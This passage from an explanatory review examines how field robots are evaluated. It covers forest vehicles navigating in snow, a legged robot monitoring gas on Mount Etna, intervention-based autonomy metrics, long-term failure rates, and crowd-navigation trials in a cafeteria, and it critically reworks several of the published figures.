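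Six of the nine methods add loop closure, which means recognising a place the vehicle has already visited. Suppose a program's estimate of the vehicle's position is 40 metres off when the vehicle returns to its starting point. If the program recognises the place, it can spread a 40-metre correction over the whole loop. But if it mistakes one stretch of forest for another, the same step distorts a correct path.

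### Measuring error and counting failures

To measure the error, Boxan and colleagues cut each run into windows whose ends lie 100 to 300 metres apart. They line up the estimated path with the satellite path at the start of the window and measure the gap between the two at the end. If $q_i$ is the true end point of window $i$, $\hat{p}_i$ the estimated one and $d_i$ the straight-line distance across the window, the error over $n$ windows is

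$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert q_i-\hat{p}_i\rVert}{d_i}.$$

The satellite data give positions but no reliable heading, so the team uses the second half of the previous window to line up the next one.

A run counts as a failure if the program stops giving positions before 95% of the run's duration has passed. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, and failed runs do not enter the average error. An invented example with ten runs shows why both figures are necessary:

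| | Eight easy runs | Two hard runs | Average error | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 2% each | 12% each | 4% | 0% |
| Program B | 2% each | stops early | 2% | 20% |

Program B did no better than program A on any run and did not finish the hard ones, yet it seems twice as accurate. The failure rate can also mislead, because it leaves out runs that a program finishes with a hopelessly wrong position. Those runs show up only in the average error.

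### Simple dead reckoning against the rest

Dead reckoning drifted by 3.6% on average, least on the paved loop and most on the two off-trail routes (5.6% and 5.4%). Before loop closure, methods that sense the surroundings drifted on average ten percentage points more than dead reckoning, although Boxan and colleagues had expected them to correct some of the drift.

That average hides a clear split between sensors. All three lidar methods beat dead reckoning on most routes, and one of them, KISS-ICP, was the only method with an error below 1%. Both radar methods did worse than dead reckoning. So did the three camera methods, apart from two improvements on single off-trail routes. In the table, the published figures come from the methods' developers, except the one for dead reckoning, which Le Gentil and colleagues measured:

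| Method | Sensor | Error in the forest | Published error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead reckoning | wheels and gyroscope | 3.6% | 1.0% (car skidding on purpose) |
| KISS-ICP | lidar | under 1% | 0.61% (KITTI, road driving) |
| 2Fast-2Lamaa | lidar | 1.4% | 0.3% (Boreas, road driving) |
| cuVSLAM | camera | 8.7% | 0.29% (EuRoC, indoor drone flights) |
| ORORA | radar | 13% | 4.05% (MulRan, city driving) |

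The ratios are rough because the windows and formulas differ between datasets. But a camera method did 30 times worse in the forest than on the dataset its developers chose, so the forest clearly had conditions that the dataset lacked.

Dead reckoning has been more accurate on the road than it was in the forest. Le Gentil and colleagues had a driver pull the handbrake in sharp turns during a snowstorm to break the method's assumption that wheels don't slip, and the error was still only 1.0%. On the ordinary road runs of the Boreas dataset it was 0.20%, better than any radar method on the leaderboard. Each update took less than a millisecond to compute, compared with more than 100 milliseconds for the radar and lidar programs. The forest vehicle was at a disadvantage because it drove over rough, sloping ground. It also steers by running one side faster than the other, so it slips in every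 turn.

Radar Teach and Repeat, the radar method with the most failures, stopped early in 17% of its runs. Most of these failures happened at one creek crossing. As the vehicle tipped downhill, the radar's flat scanning plane tipped with it, so the radar picked up the ground on one side and empty sky on the other. The program then had too few points to match.

Loop closure reduced the error of only two of the six methods that used it. The camera method ORB-SLAM3 went from 22 percentage points worse than dead reckoning to 0.5 points worse. (The route-by-route gains that Boxan and colleagues list average only about 12 points, which doesn't match this change, but the improvement is large either way.) The lidar method 2Fast-2Lamaa improved by 0.2 points. This probably came from smoothing the path, because the method improved most on the paved loop, where it had recognised no places.

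Navtech-Radar-SLAM adds loop closure to ORORA. On the paved loop, the program found 14 matches where the team expected 12, and the error fell by 3.6 points. On the other 48 runs, it reported 9,860 matches, about 205 per run. Nearly all were false, and the error rose by 44 points on average. Different stretches of forest road look much alike in coarse radar scans, and the program accepted every match above a fixed threshold. The camera method DROID-SLAM also produced thousands of false matches, but it weights each one by confidence, and its error rose by only about half a point.

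Boxan and colleagues conclude that complex methods offer limited gains over dead reckoning and make a system much more fragile. That is fair for loop closure in this forest but too broad as a rule, since the lidar methods are also far more complex than dead reckoning and did much better. The added parts that did harm relied on assumptions that didn't hold in the forest, such as that two places that look alike are the same place, or that the vehicle stays level. Adding a part therefore carries the risk that its assumptions won't hold, and a developer who has tested only on city streets may not know what they are.

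The comparison may also make dead reckoning look better than it is. Dead reckoning depends on a model of how this particular vehicle moves, which has to suit both wheels and tracks. The team left the other methods at their original settings unless they failed on the easiest route. An expert with a month to adjust a camera method to snow could presumably improve it. But a forestry company that downloads one of these programs would probably start with the original settings too.

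The only failure of a lidar method in this comparison came from a software error unrelated to the forest, an integer overflow in which a number in the motion data grew too large for its storage. Boxan and colleagues accept that the quality of each program affects the results, and they present the trial as evidence of trends, not as a ranking. The trial also covers only one site, one vehicle and one winter. The good lidar results come from a sensor with 128 beams and a wide vertical view, and a cheaper lidar with a narrower view might do much worse.

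### Why snow defeats cameras

To compare the seasons, the team took 20 km of recordings, split equally between summer, autumn and winter, and measured the error in distance travelled over ten-metre stretches. The median error of dead reckoning rose from below 0.9% in summer to 1.8% in autumn and winter. The lidar method WILN stayed below 0.6% in all three seasons, and the radar methods changed little. Two of the three camera methods got much worse after the summer.

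Gravel, grass and ruts have thousands of small corners with enough contrast for a program to track, but fresh snow is nearly uniform. The points a program can still find are on the trees, in the upper half of the image. From summer to winter, the share of points in the lower half fell from 56% to 1.8% for ORB-SLAM3 and from 74.5% to 0.8% for cuVSLAM.

Distant trees are poor landmarks for measuring distance. A program with two lenses works out how far away a spot is from the shift $s$ between its positions in the two images:

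$$Z = \frac{fB}{s},$$

where $B$ is the distance between the lenses and $f$ the focal length in pixels. A small error $\delta$ in the shift causes an error of about $Z^2\delta/(fB)$ in the distance, so a spot ten times as far away has an error a hundred times as large. With lenses 12 cm apart, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a shift that is wrong by half a pixel, the error is about 4 cm for a stone 3 metres away and almost 4 metres for a tree 30 metres away.

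Distant points hardly move in the picture as the vehicle drives forward. The program can still use the trees to tell which way the vehicle is facing, but without points on the ground to track, it can barely tell how far the vehicle has gone. DROID-SLAM stores a new reference image only when the view has changed enough. In one ten-second stretch, it stored 25 images in summer and one in winter.

The errors were larger when the systems found fewer spots on the ground. ORB-SLAM3's error was below 1% when it found close to 2,000 spots in the lower half of the image, and rose steeply when it found fewer than 500. cuVSLAM's error was below 1% with more than 175 spots per image and above 7% with fewer than 50, which happened only in winter.

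This is a correlation, and winter also brings low sun and short days, but some winter images support the explanation. Where the vehicle drove on ploughed roads, faced a rough snowbank or followed the tracks of an earlier vehicle, DROID-SLAM assigned high confidence to the lower half of the picture and its error stayed low. A rear camera, which filmed the vehicle's own fresh tracks, also lost far fewer spots than the front one. Blank snow therefore seems to cause the trouble, rather than winter as such. A rear-facing camera might help a robot measure its movement, but the next snowfall will cover the tracks, so they are no use as landmarks for later visits.

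### Using a map from another season

A robot that repeats a route can compare what it senses with a map from an earlier run. *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (2021), a field report from the same laboratory, had found that a lidar method could lose its position after a snowstorm. To test this over a year, Boxan and colleagues built maps from one run each in June, October and January. They then used recordings from August, November and March to check whether five of the methods could find their position on these maps. They deliberately made the test hard by not letting any method update its map in between.

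2Fast-2Lamaa did best, and its errors were mostly about as low as they were without an old map. WILN completed most of its runs, but its error reached 44.5% when it used a summer map in winter. That run still counts as a success under the failure rule, although no vehicle could drive using a position estimate that inaccurate. Radar Teach and Repeat lost its position at the start in almost every combination that involved winter. cuVSLAM could not find its starting position on any map from a different day, and ORB-SLAM3 lost its position within the first 100 metres.

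ORB-SLAM3's poor result seems to contradict an earlier comparison on one of the routes. In that comparison, Boxan and colleagues gave four methods a map from 29 January, and ORB-SLAM3 had the lowest error on four of nine visits. But the program could continue without the map when it failed to find its position, and could later correct itself by loop closure. The team left open whether its low errors came from these corrections or from recognising the forest across seasons. The later test, in which the program could not continue without the map, suggests that they came from the corrections.

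### Letting the vehicle drive itself in March

In teach and repeat, a person drives a route once while the program stores a chain of small local maps, and the vehicle then follows the route by itself. Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation*, tried this in March 2025 on a 570-metre route. The route leaves a ploughed road over a snowbank, passes through a narrow gate into the forest, turns sharply and drops back to the road between two more snowbanks. They used routes that people had taught the vehicle 4, 44 and 113 days earlier, once with radar and once with lidar. They first flattened the trail with a snowmobile, so the vehicle did not have to drive through untouched deep snow.

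These are the results for radar:

| Route taught on | Snow depth at the time | Autonomy rate | Distance driven autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November | none | 84.1% | 218 of 577 m |
| 29 January | 0.92 m | 91.8% | 558 of 570 m |
| 13 March | 1.07 m | 100% | no satellite data |

The autonomy rate for November makes the run look more successful than it was. The 218 metres are only 38% of the route, so the rate presumably covers just the part before the team gave up. The January figures are also inconsistent, since 558 of 570 metres would be 98%. The only complete run used the newest route, which is listed as one day old in the results but four days old in the description of the experiment.

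With the January route, the radar never lost the vehicle's position while it was driving itself, but a person had to take over at the gate because snowdrifts had made the old path too difficult. The run with the November route failed at the sharp turn. In November, the driver had turned the vehicle on the spot, using wheels on bare ground. On tracks in deep snow, the vehicle couldn't do this, so it left the path and the radar lost its position. A person moved the vehicle further along, but the radar didn't recover and the team called off the run.

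Snow changed what the radar detected and made the vehicle move differently from what the program predicted, and both effects made it harder to find the vehicle's position. The problem was worst at snowbanks, where the radar's estimate drifted to one side as the vehicle tilted, and the controller steered the vehicle off the path to correct an error that did not exist. Even on routes less than an hour old, small deviations from the path sometimes led to faults.

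Lidar worked better in the changed surroundings, but there are no figures for how much better because the battery ran out and corrupted the logs. The main difficulty was the November route, where snowbanks up to three metres high now lined the road. The team solved this by discarding every lidar point less than 1.5 metres above the sensor, or about 2.6 metres above the ground, which left mainly trees. This method suits a forest but would not work on tundra, where nothing tall sticks out of the snow.

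Radar's weakness may be partly due to the software. The programs in the trial keep only the strongest reflections as points, and Krawciw, Lisus and colleagues (2026), in *DRT&amp;R*, argue that this works near buildings but not among bushes, which give few reliable reflections. Their newer program, which uses the whole radar image, steered the same model of vehicle for more than 10 km off-road with a typical error of 6 cm, about as good as lidar. Repeating a route taught before a metre of snow fell would be a harder test.

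### Stuck vehicles, collisions and batteries

The vehicle got partly stuck in snow 62 times, about once per kilometre, and the driver had to rock it back and forth to free it. Most of these incidents happened on uphill stretches during a single visit in January, after heavy fresh snowfall. Once the snow reached the chassis, the vehicle rested on it and the tracks spun freely. The spinning also made dead reckoning less accurate. On one route, the error rose to 15.3% on 29 January, but was only 4.6% on 10 March, when more than a metre of snow lay on the ground.

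Snow depth alone is a poor guide to whether a vehicle will get through, because the kind of snow also matters. Fresh November snow packed down under the wheels and gave them grip. Wet April snow was about the same depth, but the wheels dug it away and the vehicle got stuck. A limit based only on depth would have either ruled out the November drive or allowed the April one.

The vehicle also had 18 small collisions, mostly with boulders and small trees, and two with man-made structures, a gate and a signpost, which stopped it completely. People were driving most of the time, so these numbers are weak evidence about autonomous driving. They do suggest that even an attentive driver will hit things off the trails, and Boxan and colleagues recommend placing sensors where such impacts can't reach them. In summer, bushes up to two metres high grew over a route that had been clear in winter.

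The vehicle used about twice as much power on tracks in winter as on wheels in summer. Short winter days also left less time for driving and recharging. Battery faults ended three outings early. Deep cold can't be the only cause, because the 28 May visit lost routes to battery trouble on a day when the temperature rose from −1 °C to 25 °C.

Only one sensor failed because of the temperature. At about −25 °C, the rear camera could no longer adjust its exposure and recorded a stream of white images.

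## Four-legged robots on Mount Etna and at other rough sites

The gas a volcano gives off often changes before it erupts, on timescales from years to minutes. Volcanologists measure this gas at fumaroles, small openings in the ground that tend to cluster near active vents. The work is dangerous because the ground is loose, the gas can be toxic and explosions come with little warning. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments*, Richter, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested whether a four-legged robot could do this work on Mount Etna in Sicily.

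People drove the Quebec forest vehicle on most of its runs, but the robot on Etna steered itself while an operator watched from a safe distance and took over when necessary. The number and length of these interventions are therefore the main evidence of how well the robot performed.

A drone can sample the big plume above a vent, but gas from a fumarole thins out so quickly that the instrument has to be close to the source. Legged robots should be better suited to this ground than wheeled rovers, which have to drive slowly over boulders and loose ash to avoid tipping over.

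### The robot and its route

The robot was an ANYmal from the Swiss company ANYbotics. It weighs 50 kg and can carry 12 kg. It carried almost that much: an 8.7 kg mass spectrometer, which identifies gases by the mass of their molecules, and a cage of about 3 kg to protect it in a fall. With a full load, the battery lasts about an hour. The team limited the speed to 0.8 metres per second, about half the walking software's maximum.

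The operator marks targets on a map, and a program finds the shortest route between them along the paths in OpenStreetMap, a free online map. The program ignores slope because public elevation data have a resolution of 10 to 30 metres, too coarse to show what a robot can climb. To locate the route on the ground in front of it, the robot combines satellite positioning, which was accurate to 2 or 3 metres, with lidar scans and the movements of its legs.

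The robot doesn't walk towards the final target directly. Every two seconds, the software picks a point a short distance ahead on the route. That distance depends on how sharply the route bends:

$$L(\kappa) = L_{\min} + \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{1+|\kappa|/\kappa_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the curvature of the route and $\kappa_{\text{ref}}$ sets how strongly the robot reacts to it. The robot looks ahead by $L_{\max}$ on a straight stretch and by little more than $L_{\min}$ in a tight bend, so it doesn't cut the corner.

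A local planner then finds a path to that point using a terrain map that covers 12 by 12 metres around the robot, divided into 6 cm cells. A small neural network scores each cell from 0 to 1 for how easy it is to walk on, and the planner treats anything below 0.2 as an obstacle. A walking controller trained in simulation turns the planner's commands into leg movements.

### Three missions and seven interventions

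The first mission followed the rim of the Silvestri crater and needed four interventions. The planner overestimated the gap between two obstacles once and misjudged fine ash twice. In the fourth case, the robot took a wrong turn towards unsafe ground because the software's heading estimate was slightly wrong.

All four interventions happened where the planned route lay several metres from the real trail. OpenStreetMap had the trail in slightly the wrong place, and the bare rim had few distinctive shapes for the lidar to match, so the position estimate drifted. The software then treated small position errors as a change of direction and rotated the route. The terrain map reaches only 6 metres in each direction, so after an error of several metres the robot may be heading for a point it can't walk to, with the real trail near the edge of its map. A more accurate route might have prevented most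 of the interventions, even though their immediate causes differed.

On the second mission, the robot climbed down into the same crater, crossed its rock-covered floor and came back up without help. Loose rocks too small for the terrain map to capture sometimes shifted under its weight, but it kept its balance.

On the third mission, the robot crossed a volcanic desert of sand and sharp boulders and needed three interventions. In one case, the controller did not detect a small hole beside a rock and didn't lift a foot high enough, so the foot hit the rock repeatedly. In the other two, the robot slipped on fine sand while going uphill, and the planner set the right direction but too low a speed to overcome the slipping. In a narrow valley, the satellite positioning error grew to about 6 metres, but the lidar kept the position estimate stable.

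The operator also helped before the desert mission began. A long hill blocked the direct route to the target. It was too large for the local planner to handle and wasn't visible in the satellite images, but the operator knew about it and planned the route around it. This kind of help doesn't count as an intervention, but it wouldn't be available to a robot on an unfamiliar volcano.

### Calculating autonomy from interventions

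Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by how long a person can neglect it. Suppose a mission lasts $T$ seconds and a person controls the robot for $H$ of them, in $n$ separate interventions. The interaction effort $E$ is the average length of an intervention, and the neglect tolerance $N$ is the average time the robot runs unattended per intervention:

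$$E = \frac{H}{n}, \qquad N = \frac{T-H}{n}.$$

The share of time the robot runs autonomously follows from these two:

$$A = \frac{N}{N+E} = 1-\frac{H}{T}.$$

On this definition, neglect tolerance is the same as the mean time between interventions. The mean distance between interventions is the distance walked divided by $n$. These are the results for Etna, calculated from the figures that Richter and colleagues published:

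| | Crater rim | Crater descent | Volcanic desert | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 388 m | 250 m | 270 m | 908 m |
| Duration | 10 min 2 s | 7 min 29 s | 9 min 56 s | 27 min 27 s |
| Interventions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Time under manual control | 43 s | 0 s | 22 s | 65 s |
| Mean distance between interventions | 97 m | – | 90 m | 130 m |
| Neglect tolerance | 140 s | – | 191 s | 226 s |
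| Interaction effort | 11 s | – | 7 s | 9 s |
| Share of time autonomous | 93% | 100% | 96% | 96% |

On the rim, someone had to step in every two and a half minutes, despite the high autonomy rate in the last row. The rate is high mainly because each intervention was short. A robot that needs ten seconds of help every two and a half minutes has the same autonomy rate as one that needs four minutes of help every hour, but only the second gives its operator time to do something else.

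Olsen and Goodrich also roughly estimate how many robots one person can manage by taking the inverse of the share of attention a robot demands. This number, called fan-out, is about 14 for the rim. But it assumes that a robot in trouble can wait for the operator, which is a bad assumption if the robot is walking towards unsafe ground.

Teams also calculate these measures differently. Richter and colleagues report an attention demand of 0.0887 for the rim, although the robot was under manual control for only 7% of the time. The figures match if the team divided the autonomous time by five, since four interventions split a walk into five stretches. Dividing by the number of stretches and dividing by the number of interventions are both defensible, but with a single intervention, the first method gives half the neglect tolerance of the second.

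### How little a few interventions prove

If interventions happen independently and at a constant rate, their number on repeated walks along the rim follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for the expected number per walk runs from about 1.1, where four or more interventions would still occur 2.5% of the time, to about 10.2, where four or fewer would. The robot might therefore need help anywhere from every 356 metres to every 38 metres on average.

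It's therefore hard to say whether the crater descent was easier than the rim. If the robot needed help equally often per metre on both routes, the chance that all four interventions would fall on the rim is $(388/638)^4$, or about 14%. Pooling all three missions gives a range of 63 to 323 metres between interventions, provided the three routes are equally hard. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the interventions were not independent. Two on fine ash had the same cause, as did another two on sand.

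The autonomy rate also applies only to sites where the team considered autonomous walking safe. The gas on these three missions was helium from bottles that the team had placed along the routes. The robot detected five of the eight sources. Gusts of up to 39 km/h blew some of the gas away from its inlet, which was 75 cm above the ground. (Richter and colleagues describe one bottle in the desert but count two sources there, so they may have counted the way out and the way back separately.)

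The robot reached real fumaroles in the Laghetto crater, but an operator steered it the whole way. The path was narrow, and a small step to the side would sink its feet into deep sand. From about half a metre away, the robot measured a clear peak of sulphur dioxide that a handheld instrument had failed to register. The Etna campaign therefore showed that the robot can walk by itself on a volcano and that it can measure volcanic gas, but it did not demonstrate both at the same time.

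### Sixteen missions in forests

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger sample. Between May 2023 and July 2024, the team sent ANYmal robots through forests in Finland, Switzerland and the UK to map the trees and measure their trunks. The robots walked back and forth in parallel strips, and a safety operator followed with a remote control.

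Adding up the 16 missions and dividing by the number of interventions allows a comparison with Etna:

| | Etna, 3 missions | Forests, 16 missions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.9 km | 4.1 km |
| Duration | 27 min | 170 min |
| Interventions | 7 | 67 |
| Mean distance between interventions | 130 m | 62 m |
| Neglect tolerance | 226 s | 137 s |
| Interaction effort | 9 s | 15 s |
| Share of time autonomous | 96% | 90% |

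The Etna robot appears to have travelled about twice as far per intervention as the forest robot, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. In the forest trials, Mattamala and colleagues counted all commands within ten seconds as one intervention because their safety operators reacted differently from one another. The Etna team may have used another method. The forest team also changed its robot and software several times between missions.

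Most interventions in the forests lasted less than 20 seconds and covered less than 5 metres. They came in clusters, in places where the local planner couldn't find a way through or the robot made little progress with a new plan. The robot might walk a long way without help and then need it several times in a row, so few of its walks were close to the average of 62 metres between interventions. Mattamala and colleagues call the distribution of interventions Poisson, but the clusters suggest that the interventions were not independent.

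Vegetation may partly explain the clustering. In June 2024, the robot needed help every 33 metres in undergrowth about 50 cm high, compared with every 83 metres in a leafless oak forest in February. Undergrowth may not be the only reason, because by June the team had also switched to a different walking controller, which doesn't use the terrain map but performed better in dense undergrowth.

On one mission in Finland, the robot sank up to its body in a bog and the team had to abandon the mission. The published average distance between interventions for that mission is 30.5 metres, which is better than on five missions that nobody had to abandon. The measure counts a ten-second nudge and a mission-ending failure as one intervention each. The robot also fell once in dense undergrowth, but the autonomy figures exclude the fall because a person was steering at the time.

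A short mission can have a mediocre distance between interventions even if the robot needed none. The robot completed two missions in Switzerland with no interventions, and their published distances between interventions are 149 and 152 metres because the missions were that long.

### Little manual control, much downtime

Trials with several robots also have to measure how long the robots sit idle. In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested software that lets one operator supervise a mixed team of robots. They took three ANYmals, a four-legged Spot from Boston Dynamics and a wheeled Husky to a snowy Swiss quarry that stood in for the Moon. The robots had to map the site, find rocks and patches of coloured sand, and measure them.

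Water damaged one ANYmal in the first two days, and the robot missed the final mission. The summary of the results places this failure during the mission, but the full account places it earlier. The timing matters because work is easier to redistribute before a mission than during one.

In the final 40-minute mission, the robots needed unscheduled manual control for only 8.45% of the time, but their downtime was 52%. Downtime covers periods when a robot is idle or planning its next task, and a robot can be idle without needing manual control. Time when a person drives the robot through a task counts as active.

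Part of the downtime was a labelling error, because the Husky's software failed to register that the robot was working and recorded 81% of its time as planning. Oberacker and colleagues give a downtime of 37.8% without the Husky, but they seem to have excluded it only from the planning time and not from the idle time. Excluding it from both gives 39.5%. Much of the rest came from Spot, which stood idle for 32% of the mission because of technical problems.

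The averages also leave out the robot with water damage. Counting it as a fifth robot that did nothing would raise average downtime from 52% to 62%. It would also lower the share of manual control from 8.45% to 6.8%, which would make the team look more autonomous only because one robot was broken.

The 8.45% is an average per robot, so with four robots it still meant a lot of work for the operator. Driving robots took 31% of the operator's time, and monitoring and troubleshooting brought the total to 78% of the mission. Oberacker and colleagues consider this workload too high for longer missions and recommend a second person for remote driving.

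The success rate is also less impressive than it looks. The robots succeeded in 14 of 17 measurement tasks (82%), but the team identified only 18 of the 32 targets on the site and took scientific measurements of seven. The Husky completed six of its seven measurements, but the soil was so wet that its X-ray spectra were of little scientific use.

### Breakdowns over longer periods

Interventions every few minutes are a poor measure of how often a robot breaks down. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot used in search and rescue or by the military. One study covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, and another followed 13 robots for two years. A related thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), put the mean time between failures at 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counts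 as a failure. The control system and the parts that act on the surroundings, such as tracks and arms, failed most often. In two of the studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field.

By this standard, the Etna missions were short. A robot that breaks down every six hours on average would still have a 93% chance of getting through their 27 minutes. Richter and colleagues also report no falls in five days of testing, which is better evidence of endurance but would be more useful with the number of hours walked.

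Recent work at sea covers far more time. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports from about 450 dives by the underwater robot Sentry, totalling roughly 5,400 hours. Hardware failures were the most common, and many faults did not end the mission. When they had two language models classify the reports, the models agreed on only 68% of the classifications, partly because one counted a dive as a failure when the other counted it as a success with a fault. Carlson's range of 6 to 20 hours also comes from different definitions of failure. A team should decide what counts as a failure before the trial, or it may be tempted to choose the definition that gives the better figure.

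ANYbotics claims in *Long-term Outdoor ANYmal Trials Ensures Reliable Autonomous Performance* that an ANYmal makes its rounds at a Zurich electricity substation 365 days a year, in all weather. A year of daily rounds would be much stronger evidence of endurance than a week on a volcano. But the company doesn't report the number of rounds, falls, repairs or interventions, or whether the same robot does all the work. A substation is also likely to be easier ground than Etna, with fixed routes the robot can learn.

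NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) published more figures for ERNEST, a four-wheeled prototype that can lift its wheels over obstacles. In March 2026 the rover drove 26 km across the Colorado Desert in California in 37 hours of driving over seven days, including at night. NASA JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026) reports "minimal intervention" by the engineers who followed the rover, but doesn't give a number. If ERNEST had needed help as often per kilometre as the robot on Etna, the engineers would have stepped in 200 times. At nine seconds each, those interventions would have taken half an hour in total, leaving the rover autonomous for 98.6% of the driving time. "Minimal" could therefore cover a wide range of intervention rates, although 26 km is a long way for a prototype.

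### The safety operator's dilemma

An operator who steps in early protects the robot but doesn't find out whether it would have recovered by itself. In the desert on Etna, the robot failed to climb a rock on the left side, then tried on the right and succeeded. If the operator had taken over after the first attempt, the mission would have had one more intervention, and the team would not have learned that the robot could solve the problem. The operator did take over when the robot's foot kept hitting a different rock, because the next step might have damaged the leg, though it might also have cleared the rock.

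It's usually sensible to step in. Suppose the robot recovers with probability $p$, a fall costs $D$ and an intervention costs $C$. The operator should intervene whenever

$$(1-p)D > C.$$

If a fall would cause €20,000 of damage and ten seconds of help would cost €10 (both figures are invented), the operator should step in unless the robot is more than 99.95% likely to recover. The number of interventions therefore depends on the price of the cargo as well as on the robot. If the same robot carried a sandbag instead of the mass spectrometer, the operator could wait, and the robot would probably seem more autonomous.

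An operator who intervenes out of caution makes a robot look less autonomous but more stable, because the falls that the operator prevents are not recorded. The five days without a fall on Etna were partly due to the operator.

A team can reduce this problem by agreeing on a rule beforehand, such as waiting 30 seconds when a robot is stuck but in no danger. It can also record whether each intervention prevented damage or just saved time, and let the robot fail where a fall would do little damage. Mattamala and colleagues merge commands given within ten seconds of each other. This makes an operator who taps the controls five times comparable with one who holds them down, but it can't correct for an operator who intervenes too soon.

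## Mobile robots in dense crowds

Many planning programs stop a robot among people even when it could get through. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner rates every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings are complex enough, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out that a way through typically exists.

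According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), the software in nearly every study before 2010 predicted where people would go, then planned the robot's path around those predictions. It did not account for people making room for someone coming towards them.

### Two people in a corridor

If a robot and the people around it are each 0.5 metres wide, and its planner requires a gap of 0.2 metres from each person, the robot's centre must stay at least 0.7 metres from the centre of any person. In a corridor 2.4 metres wide, the robot's centre must also stay between 0.25 and 2.15 metres from the left wall.

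Suppose one person approaches, 0.7 metres from the left wall. The planner doesn't know whether they will drift sideways, so it allows for a margin that grows by 0.4 metres per second. After $t$ seconds, the person blocks everything from the left wall out to

$$0.7 + 0.7 + 0.4t \text{ metres}.$$

This reaches 2.15 metres after about 1.9 seconds. If the robot would meet the person later than that, the planner finds no safe path, even though there is plenty of room.

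Better prediction would solve this case, because a planner that correctly predicted that the person would walk straight on could send the robot past on the right. Prediction doesn't help when two people walk side by side, 0.7 and 1.7 metres from the left wall. The first blocks the corridor out to 1.4 metres and the second blocks it from 1.0 metres onwards, so the robot has no path even if the planner predicts exactly where both would walk in the robot's absence. If both people moved 30 cm to the left, the robot could just get past along the right wall. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument that even perfect prediction of each individual doesn't prevent freezing if the planner has no model of cooperation.

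Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, predict everyone's paths jointly, including the robot's. Their program weights each combination of paths by how likely each path is on its own, and multiplies this by a factor for every pair at every moment:

$$1-\alpha\,e^{-d/(2h^2)}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the safety margin, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness lowers the factor. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and drops to $1-\alpha$ when they are in the same spot. The program picks the combination with the highest weight, moves the robot one step along its path in that combination, and recalculates. In the corridor, paths on which everyone shifts a little can now outweigh paths on which everyone walks straight into each other.

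### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

The team tested this in a student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology and published the results in 2013. Over about three months, a wheeled robot repeatedly crossed six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Five to thirty people were usually in the cafeteria at lunchtime. They followed no script, though signs at the doors warned them about filming.

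Diners hardly noticed the first version of the robot when there were more than 0.3 people per square metre, so the team gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, but the team gave the software data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, to imitate onboard sensors.

The 488 runs compared five ways of steering:

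- A noncooperative planner predicted each person separately and could move in any direction (126 runs).
- A cooperative planner used the joint weighting and assumed one known goal per person (89 runs).
- A multi-goal cooperative planner also considered that people might head for any of several food counters (108 runs).
- A reactive planner drove straight ahead at up to 0.3 metres per second and slowed or stopped when someone was in the way (the remaining 80 runs).
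- Six people steered the robot by remote control (85 runs).

An operator stayed within a few metres. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, the operator stopped it and the run counted as "unsafe". The measure therefore depends on an operator's judgement and doesn't count actual collisions. These are the unsafe runs, grouped by average crowd density:

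| Crowd density | Noncooperative | Cooperative, one goal | Cooperative, multi-goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
| | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Highest | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| All runs | 63% | 28% | 19% |

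Trautman and colleagues conclude that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multi-goal planner. But the noncooperative planner also faced denser crowds, with 46% of its runs in the four densest groups, compared with 19% for the multi-goal planner. If the multi-goal planner had faced the same mix of densities as the noncooperative planner, and kept its own failure rate in each group, it would have been unsafe in 32% of runs. The same adjustment gives 42% for the one-goal planner. Modelling cooperation therefore seems to have at most halved the share of unsafe runs. That is still a large effect, though the rates for the densest groups come from very few runs.

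The noncooperative planner often made the robot creep along the walls to avoid people, but the robot didn't move precisely enough to do this safely. The reactive planner had no unsafe runs, but the robot stopped moving forward above 0.55 people per square metre.

Trautman and colleagues also claim that the multi-goal planner performs comparably to human operators at densities near one person per square metre. This is true of travel time at most. All five of the planner's runs in the two densest groups were unsafe, while the human operators had no unsafe runs.

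Trautman and colleagues attempted about 800 runs and don't explain why about 300 are missing. The density scale is also uncertain. They describe one person per square metre as a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, although people at that density have space between them, and they say they normalised the values. A research summary by Trautman describes what appears to be the same screenshot as 20 people in 10 square metres, or two per square metre.

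### Market days in Lausanne

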